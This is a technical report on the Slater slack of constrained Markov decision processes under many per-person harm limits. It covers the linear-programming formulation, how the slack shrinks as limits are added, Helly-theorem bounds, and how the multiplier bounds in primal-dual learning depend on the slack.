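# Shrinking Slater slack when many per-person cost limits are imposed on a constrained Markov decision process

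## What is the Slater slack of a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of an agent that acts step by step, collects reward, and must keep one or more expected costs within fixed limits. For example, the agent might be a delivery robot that crosses a town many times a day. Each crossing exposes some residents to noise, delay or the risk of a collision, and the town could cap the expected harm to each resident separately. The Slater slack is the largest margin by which a single way of behaving can stay under every limit at once. In this example, it depends on the streets, the caps and where residents live.

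A cap on total harm would not let the town distinguish between policies that distribute the same total very differently. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a policy that is certain to harm one particular individual and another that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both policies have the same expected total harm, but psychological research suggests that people find it especially troubling to concentrate the whole risk on one person. A cap of 0.1 on each person's expected harm rules out the first policy and permits the second if n is at least ten.

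Adding other people's welfare to the agent's reward does not rule out harm either. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) gave learning agents an extra reward based on others' expected future welfare. One version lowers the reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but adds nothing for leaving them better off. Even then, they note, the best policy might cause some harm and do just enough good to offset it. Under per-person limits, benefiting one resident does not raise the cost allowed for another.

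Per-person caps don't restrict harm below the limit, so total harm can grow with the population. A policy can also concentrate harm on one identifiable group, as long as each member stays just under the cap. A designer who worries about this can add a constraint on total harm or on a group's total.

### The problem as a linear programme

An episode is a run of H steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s and moves to a next state with a probability P that depends on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Taking action a in state s at step h brings an expected reward r_h(s,a) and, for each of m people, an expected cost c_{i,h}(s,a), all between 0 and 1. Person i's limit b_i applies to the expected sum of that person's costs over the episode, so the actual sum can exceed b_i in some episodes even when the policy satisfies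 the limit.

The agent's task is to earn the most reward that the m limits permit. Without limits, working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state gives a best policy, and that policy needs no randomness. With limits, the best policy may have to randomise, and working backwards may no longer find it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress both points in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, the starting point for much of the later theory.

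The standard remedy, which they take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999, is to change the variable. In place of the policy, one works with its occupancy measure q, where q_h(s,a) is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. Summed over the steps, these probabilities give the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. The expected reward of an episode is then the sum of r_h(s,a) times q_h(s,a) over all steps, states and actions, or r·q for short, and person i's expected cost is c_i·q. Both are linear in q. The problem becomes a linear programme: maximise r·q subject to

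- c_i·q ≤ b_i for each person i = 1, …, m;
- Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) q_{h−1}(s′,a′) for every state s and every step h after the first;
- Σ_a q_1(s,a) = μ(s) for every state s, where μ is the distribution of the starting state;
- q_h(s,a) ≥ 0 throughout.

The second and third lines ensure that the agent is in a state only as often as it arrives there. Any q that satisfies them comes from a policy, whose action probabilities are q_h(s,a) divided by the total for state s at step h. A mixture of two such q's also satisfies these lines. Each additional resident with a limit adds one inequality to the first line and leaves the other lines unchanged.

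Under a given q, person i has a margin of b_i − c_i·q. Take the smallest margin over all m people, then choose q to make that smallest margin as large as possible:

ρ = max over q of min over i of (b_i − c_i·q).

This quantity, ρ, is the Slater slack. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula, with costs shifted so that every limit is zero, and describes ρ as the margin of the "most feasible" solution. If ρ is positive, some policy keeps everyone strictly below the limit. If ρ is zero, some policy meets all the limits, but every such policy leaves at least one person exactly at the limit. If ρ is negative, no policy meets all the limits, and |ρ| is the smallest amount by which the worst-treated person's cost can exceed the limit.

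### Two routes

For example, a robot makes one choice per episode, taking route A with probability p and route B otherwise. One person lives beside each route, and the robot causes that person one unit of harm when it passes. The expected cost is therefore p for the person beside A and 1 − p for the person beside B. The limits on these costs are a and b respectively, both between 0 and 1. The robot earns a reward of 1 for taking route A, which is shorter, and nothing for taking route B.

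The two margins are a − p and b − (1 − p). They add up to a + b − 1 whatever p is, so the smaller one cannot exceed half of that sum. It reaches half when the two are equal, at p = (1 + a − b)/2. Hence

ρ = (a + b − 1)/2.

With limits of 0.6 and 0.6, the slack is 0.1, reached at p = 0.5. The limits permit any p from 0.4 to 0.6, so the robot has to randomise, since always taking the same route breaks someone's limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) describes the slack as a measure of the size of the feasible region. That is fairly literal here, because the interval of permitted p is 0.2 wide, twice the slack. The description is looser in larger problems, because ρ measures how far inside the limits a policy can get, not how many policies meet them. With limits of 0.5 and 0.5, only p = 0.5 is permitted and ρ is zero. With limits of 0.4 and 0.4, ρ is −0.1.

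The Slater slack does not depend on the reward. The permitted policy with the highest reward has p = 0.6, which leaves no margin for the person beside A. The policy that attains the slack has p = 0.5 and a lower reward.

### Multipliers, and where Slater comes in

A common way of solving such a problem replaces the hard limits with penalties. The Lagrangian is r·q − Σ_i λ_i (c_i·q − b_i), where the Lagrange multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of person i's cost. At the optimum, λ_i is the rate at which the best achievable reward improves as limit i loosens, provided that this reward changes smoothly (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). A limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. In the example with limits of 0.6, raising a by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.01 and raising b doesn't change it, so the multipliers are 1 and 0. A primal-dual algorithm searches for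 the policy and multipliers together. It improves the policy under the current multipliers, then raises the multiplier of every limit that the policy breaks and lowers the others.

Slater's condition requires a point that satisfies the constraints strictly, which for a CMDP means ρ > 0. In convex optimisation it guarantees strong duality, meaning that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original. Boyd and Vandenberghe add that linear constraints need not hold strictly for strong duality to hold. The constraints of a CMDP are linear in q, so strong duality still holds at ρ = 0, and Lagrange multipliers can still be used. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) likewise proves duality without Slater's condition for problems where the agent runs indefinitely rather than in episodes, and uses the condition only to bound the multipliers. A small slack therefore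 leaves the formulation valid but weakens the bound on the multipliers, which many analyses of learning rely on.

### Units and the baseline margin

Slack is measured in the same units as the cost accumulated over an episode. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, it can be as large as the episode length H, so it has to be judged relative to H. A slack of 2 is large when H is 4 but small when H is 100. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, divide costs and limits by H before comparing their results with those for single-step problems, which turns these slacks into 0.5 and 0.02.

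The slack also depends on the units used to measure each person's harm. Beckers and colleagues observe that summing harms presumes that one person's unit counts the same as another's. Separate limits avoid this presumption in determining which policies are permitted, but not in determining the slack. For example, halving both the cost scale and the limit of the person beside B leaves the permitted policies unchanged, but the margins become 0.6 − p and (p − 0.4)/2, the best compromise moves to p ≈ 0.53, and ρ drops from 0.1 to about 0.067. The minimum in the definition compares margins between people, so ρ is meaningful only after somebody has put their harms on a common scale.

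Once the scale is set, the transitions, costs and limits determine ρ, regardless of which algorithm is used or whether anyone knows its value. Methods that must never break a limit, even while learning, usually start from a policy already known to be safe, and the baseline margin ρ₀ is the smallest margin that this policy leaves. If the robot starts with p = 0.42, the person beside A has a margin of 0.18 and the person beside B has only 0.02, so ρ₀ is 0.02, although the problem's slack ρ is 0.1. The baseline margin ρ₀ can never exceed ρ, which is a maximum over all policies, and Zuo and Stradi emphasise that ρ₀ may be far smaller. In their set-up, the learner has only upper bounds on the safe policy's costs and computes the margin from those, so loose bounds shrink ρ₀ further, even if the policy's true costs are well within the limits.

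### Scoring a learner

A learner that does not know the transitions or the costs must learn them by running episodes. Let T be the number of episodes, q_t the occupancy measure of the policy in episode t, and q* that of the best policy that respects the limits. Regret is the total reward lost relative to q*, Σ_t (r·q* − r·q_t). It can be negative when the learner breaks the limits. For example, a robot that always takes route A breaks a limit in every episode but earns 1 per episode, while the best permitted policy earns 0.6. Regret therefore means little without a separate measure of violations.

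Signed violation is the total of c_i·q_t − b_i over the episodes, for whichever person has the largest total. Positive violation adds up only the excesses, again for the person with the largest total. Suppose the robot alternates, A one day and B the next, with limits of 0.6. Each resident is 0.4 over the limit on one day and 0.6 under it on the other. After 1,000 episodes the signed violation is −100, which looks safe, but the positive violation is 200. The signed total is lower because days under the limit offset days over it, which Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that, in practice, driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having crashed into a wall in this one.

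A coin toss every morning sends the robot past each house just as often as strict alternation does, and it counts as no violation. But under alternation each day has a certain victim, known in advance, while the coin spreads the risk. Beckers and colleagues draw this contrast between their two policies. Of the two measures, only positive violation captures this difference. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, also treat positive violation as the stronger measure, since safe play late on cannot cancel large violations in the early episodes.

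Other work evaluates only the final policy. Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count it in episodes. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, count draws from a simulator that can start from any state and action. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy may exceed each limit by up to ε, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed any. Relaxed feasibility is equivalent to raising every limit by ε, which also raises the slack by ε, so a tolerance of 0.05 increases the example's slack from 0.1 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues treat a single constraint and leave multiple constraints to future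 work, whereas Buckley and colleagues apply each standard to all constraints at once, which is the case that matters for a town.

### Notation

From here on, m is the number of people with limits, T the number of episodes, H the length of an episode, ρ the slack and ρ₀ the baseline margin. Notation varies across the literature.

| Source | m | T | H | ρ | Margin of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
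| Efroni and colleagues | I | K | H | no symbol | the denominator of their "ρ" |
| Müller and colleagues | I | K | H | no symbol | Ξ |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | K | H | ζ | b − c⁰ |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | m | T | H | ρ | none |
| Zuo and Stradi | m | T | L | ρ | d |

Müller and colleagues, like Buckley and colleagues, write each limit as a lower bound on a "constraint reward" instead of an upper bound on a cost. Replacing each step's cost c with a constraint reward of 1 − c converts between the two forms and leaves all margins unchanged. Müller and colleagues assume that a strictly safe policy exists but do not give it to the learner. Their Ξ is the margin of that policy, so it can be any positive number up to ρ.

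The symbol ρ is the easiest notation to misread. In Efroni and colleagues' paper, it is the reward lost by following a strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin. For the coin-tossing robot, this ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and for a given loss of reward it grows as the margin shrinks. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) uses the name "Slater gap" for a ratio of the same kind.

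Some definitions are also stricter. When costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, Stradi and colleagues (2024) require a single policy to keep its margin in every episode. Their 2026 paper uses a still stricter definition, the margin at the worst state and action the policy ever visits. Under that definition, the two-route problem with limits of 0.6 has a slack of −0.4, because whichever route the robot is on, someone is 0.4 over the limit at that moment, and the definition doesn't average over the coin toss.

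### The difficulty

Many bounds on regret, violation or the number of episodes for learning in CMDPs contain the factor 1/ρ. As Stradi and colleagues remark in the 2024 paper, analyses normally treat ρ as a constant that does not depend on T and keep 1/ρ in the bound. That is reasonable for a fixed list of people, but ρ can shrink as m grows. Suppose that only the person beside route A has a limit, of 0.6. The robot can then always take route B, so the slack is 0.6. If the person beside B is given the same limit, the slack falls to 0.1 and 1/ρ rises from less than 2 to 10, although the streets and the robot are the same as before.

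## Why does adding per-person limits shrink the slack, and how fast?

In a fixed problem, adding a limit can lower the slack or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. For example, the slack fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the person beside route B got a limit. As the population grows, the slack can settle at a positive value, tend to zero or turn negative, depending on whose limits the newcomers' limits conflict with. The results below follow from the definition of ρ, linear-programming duality and Helly's theorem on convex sets.

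### An extra limit never raises the slack

Write ρ_m for the slack when the first m people have limits, and let person m+1 arrive with another. Under any given policy, the smallest margin is now either the old smallest margin or the newcomer's, whichever is lower. No policy's smallest margin goes up, so the best smallest margin over all policies doesn't either:

ρ_{m+1} ≤ ρ_m.

The two are equal exactly when some policy that attains ρ_m also leaves the newcomer a margin of at least ρ_m.

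This argument requires that the states, actions, transitions, and existing people's costs and limits stay the same when someone is added. If the newcomer's house adds a new street, the robot has a new option, and the slack can rise.

Adding one person's limit can shrink the slack a lot. Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, study a close relative of ρ called the margin. For a set of vectors a_1, …, a_n, the margin is the largest value that a unit vector u can achieve for its smallest product with any a_i. It is positive if some u has a positive product with every a_i, and they describe it as a measure of how well conditioned the problem is. Adding one vector can cut a positive margin sharply even when the system remains solvable, contrary to their remark that the margin then changes only slightly. For example, the vector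 (1, 0) alone has a margin of 1, but adding (−0.96, 0.28), which points almost the opposite way, leaves the system solvable and cuts the margin to about 0.14. The size of the drop depends on how far the new person's interests oppose those of the people already there.

### A formula in terms of weights

The slack is itself the answer to a linear programme: choose an occupancy measure q and a number s to make s as large as possible, subject to c_i·q + s ≤ b_i for every person i. Now give each person a weight w_i ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1. Multiplying each person's inequality by that person's weight and adding them all up gives

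s ≤ Σ_i w_i b_i − Σ_i w_i c_i·q.

The first sum is the weighted limit, w·b for short, and the second is the weighted harm that the policy causes. Let C(w) be the least weighted harm that any policy can achieve. Then no policy can give everyone a margin above w·b − C(w), and this is true for every choice of weights. By linear-programming duality, the lowest of these ceilings is exactly the slack:

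ρ = min over w of [w·b − C(w)].

Finding C(w) is an ordinary control problem without limits, in which the cost of each step is Σ_i w_i c_{i,h}(s,a). It can be solved by working backwards from the last step. Any set of weights therefore gives an upper bound on ρ, and any policy's smallest margin gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, they equal the slack.

The formula also describes a game in which a designer picks a random mixture of deterministic policies, an opponent picks a person, and the designer receives that person's margin. The opponent's best random choice of person is a minimising w. The same formula follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which neither side of such a game loses by announcing its mixture first. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that this theorem and linear-programming duality each follow from the other by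 a simple reduction. The same identity appears in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The largest achievable margin on the worst training example equals a minimum over weightings of the examples, and *A Boosting Framework on Grounds of Online Learning* (2014) derives this directly from von Neumann's theorem. People correspond to training examples, and deterministic policies to classifiers.

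In the two-route problem with limits of 0.6, we give weight w to the person beside A and 1 − w to the person beside B. The weighted limit is 0.6 for every w. The weighted harm is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). The robot minimises it by always taking the route whose resident has the smaller weight, so C(w) is the smaller of w and 1 − w. The ceiling 0.6 − C(w) is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.1, as before.

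### Whose limits conflict

Suppose w is a minimising set of weights. Under every policy, the weighted average of the margins is at most ρ. Under a policy that attains the slack, every margin is at least ρ, so everyone with a positive weight must have a margin of exactly ρ. Removing the limits for people with zero weight leaves the slack at ρ, because removing limits cannot lower it and the same weights still cap it at ρ.

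If several people have positive weight, their limits therefore conflict, because a policy that gives one of them more slack than ρ gives another less than ρ. If only one person has positive weight, ρ is that person's limit minus the least harm the agent can cause them.

The weights are not always unique. If ten people beside route A have the same limit, they can share A's weight of 0.5 in any proportion, so the formula determines their total weight but not each person's share. The weights also differ from the Lagrange multipliers, which depend on the reward. In the two-route problem, the multipliers were 1 and 0, while the weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

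*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "conflict" in a more local sense. It calls two constraints conflicting if they push the policy in conflicting directions, and redundant if they push it in almost the same direction. In its driving example, keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions are redundant for the current policy, while keeping to the lane and maintaining a minimum speed conflict. This classification compares only two constraints at a time and can change as the policy changes. A conflict in the sense of the weights can involve three or more people, even if no two of them conflict. For example, if three routes have one resident each and every resident's limit is 0.3, any two residents can have their full margin of 0.3, because the robot can always take the third route. With all three limits in place, no policy satisfies them, because the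 expected harms must add up to 1 and the limits add up to only 0.9. Equal weights give ρ = 0.3 − 1/3, or about −0.033.

If ρ is negative, the minimising weights prove that no policy can meet all the limits, because even the smallest achievable weighted harm exceeds the weighted limit. By Gordan's theorem, the classical counterpart in Ramdas and Peña's setting, either some vector has a positive inner product with every a_i or some weighted average of the a_i is zero, but not both.

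### Two simple ceilings

Particular choices of weights give bounds that are easy to check. Equal weights of 1/m give the pooled bound:

ρ ≤ (b_1 + … + b_m − least total harm)/m,

where the least total harm is the smallest sum of everyone's expected costs under any policy. Putting all the weight on one person shows that ρ is at most b_i minus the least harm the agent can cause that person. Costs are never negative, so

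ρ ≤ the smallest single limit.

If a town gives one resident a limit of 0.001, the slack is at most 0.001, whatever everyone else's limits are. This second ceiling is exact if the agent has a harmless option. For example, if the robot may stay in its depot all day, everyone has a margin equal to their full limit, so ρ equals the smallest limit. A million residents with limits of 0.1 then leave a slack of 0.1. A robot in its depot delivers nothing, but the slack doesn't depend on the reward. More generally, if some policy causes nobody more than h units of harm, the slack is at least the smallest limit minus h.

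When every limit is sizeable, the slack can be small only if the agent cannot avoid harming somebody. The pooled bound caps the slack at the average limit minus the average unavoidable harm. If the average limit is 0.5 and the average unavoidable harm is 0.3, the slack is at most 0.2 for any number of people. The bound forces the slack towards zero only if the average limit approaches the average unavoidable harm.

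### More people on the same two streets

Now let n people live beside each of the two routes. Everyone beside A has the same expected cost, p, and everyone beside B has 1 − p. On each street, only the lowest limit can therefore affect the slack:

ρ = (lowest limit beside A + lowest limit beside B − 1)/2.

If all the limits are 0.6, the slack is 0.1 whether there are two residents or two million, because duplicate limits change nothing. If one person beside A instead has a limit of 0.51, the slack falls to (0.51 + 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.055. If one person beside B then gets a limit of 0.49, the robot must take route A exactly 51% of the time, and the slack is zero even if thousands of other people still have limits of 0.6.

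With 1,000 people on each street and only those two stricter limits, the average limit is 0.5999 and the average unavoidable harm is 0.5, so the pooled bound is still 0.0999. This is too high because the bound weights everyone equally. Putting weight 0.5 on each of the two people with stricter limits gives the correct answer, zero.

If limits vary from person to person, a larger population is more likely to include somebody strict on each side. Suppose that the town sets each limit independently and uniformly at random between 0.5 and 1. The lowest of n such limits averages 0.5 + 0.5/(n+1), so the expected slack is 0.5/(n+1). With 500 people on each street, 1,000 in all, it is about 0.001. Other ways of setting limits lead to quite different results:

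| How each limit is set | Expected slack, n people per street | Value at n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5/(n+1) | 0.0010 |
| From 0.5 to 1, with density rising in a straight line from zero at 0.5 | about 0.44/√n | 0.020 |
| 0.5 or 0.6, with equal probability | 0.1/2ⁿ | practically 0 |
| Uniform from 0.55 to 1 | 0.05 + 0.45/(n+1) | 0.051 |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 1 | −0.1 + 0.6/(n+1) | −0.099 |

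As more people are added, the slack approaches a value that depends only on the strictest limits that can occur. That value is zero in the top three rows because the lowest possible limits, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to exactly the one unit of harm that the robot has to cause. If the minimum is slightly higher, some slack remains however many people arrive. The limits become incompatible if it is lower, and in the last row the expected slack is already zero with five people per street. How fast the slack shrinks depends on how common the strictest limits are. If few people have limits near 0.5, as in the second row, the expected slack at n = 500 is about 20 times as large as in the uniform case.

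Bounds that contain 1/ρ are more sensitive to this variation than the average slack suggests. In the uniform case from 0.5 to 1, the average of 1/ρ is about 4n for large n, or 2,000 at n = 500, whereas inverting the average slack gives only about 1,000. In the last row, the average of 1/|ρ| is infinite for every n because ρ can be positive or negative and has a real chance of being arbitrarily close to zero.

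Cheung, Cucker and Hauser, in *On Tail Decay and Moment Estimates of a Condition Number*, prove results of both kinds for random systems of linear inequalities. Their paper is the closest to a general study of how the margin depends on the number of constraints. They draw directions a_1, a_2, … independently and uniformly from a sphere of fixed dimension and look for a non-zero x with a_i·x ≤ 0 for every i. Their condition number is the inverse of the absolute margin. In three or more dimensions, its average is infinite once there are at least as many constraints as dimensions. As the number of constraints grows, the condition number approaches 1 with probability one, because the margin tends to −1, its lowest possible value. The proof covers the sphere with finitely many small caps. Eventually every cap contains one of the random directions, so for every x some a_i points almost the same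 way, and x clearly violates that constraint. The final step also uses monotonicity, meaning that an added constraint can't enlarge the region that the others leave free.

In that model, the margin falls below zero as limits are added. Residents' limits are easier to satisfy together than limits in random directions, because harm is never negative, many people are harmed by the same actions, and an agent may have a harmless option. Directions drawn uniformly from the sphere have none of these features, so the model's prediction of certain infeasibility does not carry over to a town.

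### Splitting a budget and adding streets

Strict individuals are not the only cause of a small slack. A designer may also divide a fixed allowance among more and more people. Suppose that a town has N streets with one resident each, and that each day the robot takes one street and causes its resident one unit of harm. The town allows 1.2 units of expected harm in total and splits it equally, so that each resident has a limit of 1.2/N. If the robot chooses its street uniformly at random, everyone has an expected cost of 1/N and a margin of 0.2/N. The pooled bound is (1.2 − 1)/N, which is the same number. Hence

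ρ = 0.2/N.

With two streets, this is the original problem, where the limits are 0.6 and the slack ρ is 0.1. With 1,000 streets, ρ is 0.0002 and 1/ρ is 5,000.

In relative terms, though, these limits are no stricter than before. Each one is still 20% above an equal share of the harm, and the slack is still a sixth of each limit. Multiplying all costs and limits by N would restore the absolute slack to 0.2, but the cost of a single step could then be as high as N instead of 1.

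Different towns are different problems here, because each new resident comes with a new street, so monotonicity does not apply. A change in the rule for setting limits can even reverse the trend. If every resident has a limit of 0.1 whatever the size of the town, the same calculation gives

ρ = 0.1 − 1/N.

With five streets the slack is −0.1, because five people with limits of 0.1 each cannot take a whole unit of harm. The slack rises to zero at ten streets, 0.05 at 20 and 0.099 at 1,000. It cannot exceed 0.1, by the smallest-limit bound. Adding streets to this town makes the limits easier to satisfy because more people share the same harm.

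That depends on the total harm staying at one unit. Suppose instead that every newcomer also orders a parcel, so that the robot makes N trips a day, each of which harms one resident. The N residents then share N units of harm, so no policy can keep everyone's expected cost below 1. At every population size, limits of 0.1 would be impossible to meet, and limits of 1.2 would leave a slack of 0.2. To predict how growth changes the slack, we need to know how both the limits and the unavoidable harm change with the population.

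### At most D + 1 people determine the slack

For a fixed problem, let D be the dimension of the set of occupancy measures, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe q once it satisfies the flow equations. Any population, however large, contains a group of at most D + 1 people whose limits alone give the same slack as everyone's limits together.

The proof uses Helly's theorem, as stated in *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015). If every d + 1 or fewer of a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then all the sets do. For a CMDP and a given margin s, let K_i be the set of occupancy measures q that leave person i a margin of at least s. Each K_i is convex because costs are linear in q, and if a policy gives everyone a margin of at least s, its occupancy measure lies in every K_i.

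Let s be the lowest slack that any group of at most D + 1 people would have on its own. Every such group then has a policy that gives all its members a margin of s, so the corresponding sets K_i have a common point. By Helly's theorem, all the K_i have a common point, so the slack for the whole population is at least s. By monotonicity it is also at most s, so it equals s and is determined by the group with the lowest slack.

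Amenta and colleagues also survey quantitative versions of the theorem, which are used to show that a whole family of sets has a large intersection when every small group of them does. The original theorem is enough for studying the slack, because a policy gives everyone a margin of s exactly when it satisfies every limit tightened by s.

The two-route problem has D = 1, since p alone describes a policy, so at most two people matter, namely the person with the lowest limit on each street. With three routes, D = 2, so at most three people matter, and the example with limits of 0.3 needs all three. In general, D is at most S·(A − 1)·H for a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, because the agent has A − 1 free probabilities to choose in each state at each step. With 50 junctions, four directions and 20 steps, that bound is 3,000. The number of people who matter can be much lower. If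 the harm to each person depends only on how often the robot uses each of k streets, at most k + 1 people matter, by the same proof applied to those k frequencies.

A related result in optimisation under uncertainty is easy to confuse with this one. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) defines a support scenario as a constraint whose removal changes the solution, and reports that a convex problem with n variables has at most n of them. With D coordinates for q and one more variable for s, the bound is again D + 1. But support scenarios may not be enough to determine ρ. If two people with limits of 0.6 live on each of the two streets, removing any one person changes nothing, so there are no support scenarios. Yet removing both people beside A would raise the slack from 0.1 to 0.6. The version based on Helly's theorem works even with such duplicates, because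 it guarantees only that some small group is enough to determine ρ.

Randomised policies are essential to this result because they make the set of occupancy measures convex. For example, suppose the robot makes 20 yes-or-no choices in each episode. Each possible sequence of 20 answers belongs to one resident, who suffers a unit of harm each time the robot's answer matches the one in their sequence. Everyone has a limit of 19. There are just over a million residents, yet the slack is 9. Tossing a fair coin for each choice causes each resident 10 units of harm in expectation, which leaves a margin of 9. Two residents with exactly opposite sequences suffer 20 units between them whatever the robot does. No policy can therefore leave both a margin above 9, so the slack would be the same if they were the only two residents.

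If the robot may not randomise, it has to follow one sequence, and the resident with that sequence suffers 20 units, one more than the limit. If any one of the million residents were removed, the robot could follow that person's sequence and satisfy everyone else, so every limit matters. Amenta and colleagues describe the same jump for points with whole-number coordinates, where a theorem of Doignon requires checking groups of up to 2^d sets instead of d + 1.

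### When the slack tends to zero

The D + 1 result limits how many people determine the slack at one time, but not how small the slack can get, because the group can change with each arrival. In the town with random limits, two people always determine the slack, and occasionally a stricter newcomer replaces one of them. If there are only finitely many kinds of resident, with the same costs and limit within each kind, the slack stops shrinking once every kind is present.

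Suppose that people keep arriving without end in a fixed problem. The slack then tends to zero exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- some policy satisfies every limit, including those of everyone yet to arrive;
- no policy gives all of these people a margin of at least some common positive amount.

The first condition rules out a negative limiting value and the second rules out a positive one. This is because, for any margin, the policies that give it to the first m people form a closed and bounded set, and each set contains the next as m grows. If none of these sets is empty, at least one policy belongs to all of them and so gives everyone that margin. When the slack tends to zero, there are groups of at most D + 1 people whose weighted limits come arbitrarily close to the least weighted harm. This can happen when individual limits approach zero, or when limits stay large but leave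 conflicting people less and less room, as in the two-route town.

The slack can therefore stay positive even with infinitely many limits. In *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) study problems with a continuum of limits, such as a ship that must keep its expected pollution below a threshold at every point of a region. They write the problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures with infinitely many inequalities. They assume throughout that an optimal policy satisfying all the limits exists, so the slack can be zero or positive.

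Costs and limits in such problems often vary smoothly from place to place, which restricts how much a newcomer can lower the slack. If the newcomer's margin differs from an existing resident's by at most 0.01 under every policy, then a policy that attains the old slack gives the newcomer a margin at most 0.01 below it, so ρ falls by at most 0.01. Once a street is well covered, adding people between existing neighbours therefore does little to lower the slack. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same kind of continuity. They warn that replacing the continuum with a list of separate limits ignores the similarity of nearby limits and makes the method extremely inefficient. One of their algorithms starts from a single limit, solves the problem, finds the place where the resulting policy exceeds the threshold most, adds the limit for that place and repeats until the worst excess is within a set tolerance.

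Learning theory for CMDPs usually treats the number of constraints and the slack as separate quantities. In Zuo and Stradi's regret bound for a learner with a known safe policy, the margin is a separate factor, and m enters the algorithm's step size only through a logarithm. Buckley and colleagues give a sample complexity for strict feasibility proportional to m³/ρ² in this report's notation, with no assumption about how ρ depends on m. They expect m to be far smaller than the number of states in most applications, because people usually design constraints by hand. But a rule that gives every resident a limit can generate thousands of constraints automatically. If those limits are equal shares of a fixed budget, as in the town with N streets, 1/ρ² grows with the square of the population, in addition to the growth from m³.

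## What happens to the Lagrange multipliers as the slack shrinks?

A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily harm to one person counts. Many learning algorithms need an upper bound on the multipliers before they start, and the standard bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the slack. This bound grows without limit as the slack shrinks, but the optimal multipliers may not change at all. In the two-route problem they are 1 and 0 whether the slack is 0.1 or a millionth. At zero slack, optimal multipliers still exist, but the set of them becomes unbounded.

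### Deriving the bound

For given multipliers λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves:

g(λ) = max over q of [r·q + Σ_i λ_i (b_i − c_i·q)].

The optimal multipliers λ* minimize g. Strong duality holds even at zero slack, so the minimum is r·q*, the reward of the best permitted policy.

Now take any other policy, with occupancy measure q̄, and write s_i = b_i − c_i·q̄ for the margin it leaves person i. Since g is a maximum over all policies, it is at least as large as the value that q̄ achieves:

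r·q* = g(λ*) ≥ r·q̄ + Σ_i λ*_i s_i.

Moving r·q̄ to the other side gives

Σ_i λ*_i s_i ≤ r·q* − r·q̄.

The right-hand side is the reward gap, the amount of reward that the agent loses by following q̄ instead of the best permitted policy. If q̄ keeps everyone strictly below the limit, every s_i is at least as large as the smallest one, so the sum of the multipliers is at most the reward gap divided by the smallest margin. For a policy that attains the slack, the smallest margin is ρ:

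Σ_i λ*_i ≤ (r·q* − r·q̄)/ρ ≤ H/ρ.

The last step uses only the fact that an episode's reward lies between 0 and H. Efroni and colleagues prove the bound this way, adapting a theorem from a textbook by Amir Beck.

### What algorithms use it for

If nothing stops a primal-dual algorithm from raising the price of a limit that the policy keeps breaking, the penalties can grow until they swamp the reward. In the primal-dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, a price ceiling B, equal to the reward gap divided by the smallest margin, enters in several places:

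- After each episode, the algorithm moves every price in proportion to the estimated violation, then clips it to the range from 0 to B.
- The step size for prices is B/(H√(mT)), so a higher ceiling means larger price changes.
- With m prices of up to B each, the reward and penalties of an episode can add up to H(1 + mB). The step size for the policy is inversely proportional to this amount, so a higher ceiling means slower changes of policy.

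The last effect can be large. Suppose both limits in the two-route problem are 0.501, so that ρ is 0.001. A ceiling of B = 1 would be high enough for the correct multipliers, and the scale 1 + mB would then be 3. A designer who knows only ρ has to set B = H/ρ = 1,000, which raises the scale to 2,001 and makes each policy step 667 times smaller.

If the ceiling on the multipliers is too low, a policy can gain by breaking the limits. Suppose the limits are 0.6, the multiplier for the person beside route A can't exceed 0.5, and the multiplier for the person beside route B is zero. A robot that always takes route A gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for exceeding the limit. That leaves 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 that the best permitted policy gets. Efroni and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let the penalty weight M be at least twice the sum of the optimal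 multipliers. If a policy's reward shortfall plus M times its worst violation is at most δ, then its worst violation is at most 2δ/M. This holds because breaking limits by up to v raises the reward by at most v times the sum of the optimal multipliers, which is no more than half the penalty of Mv.

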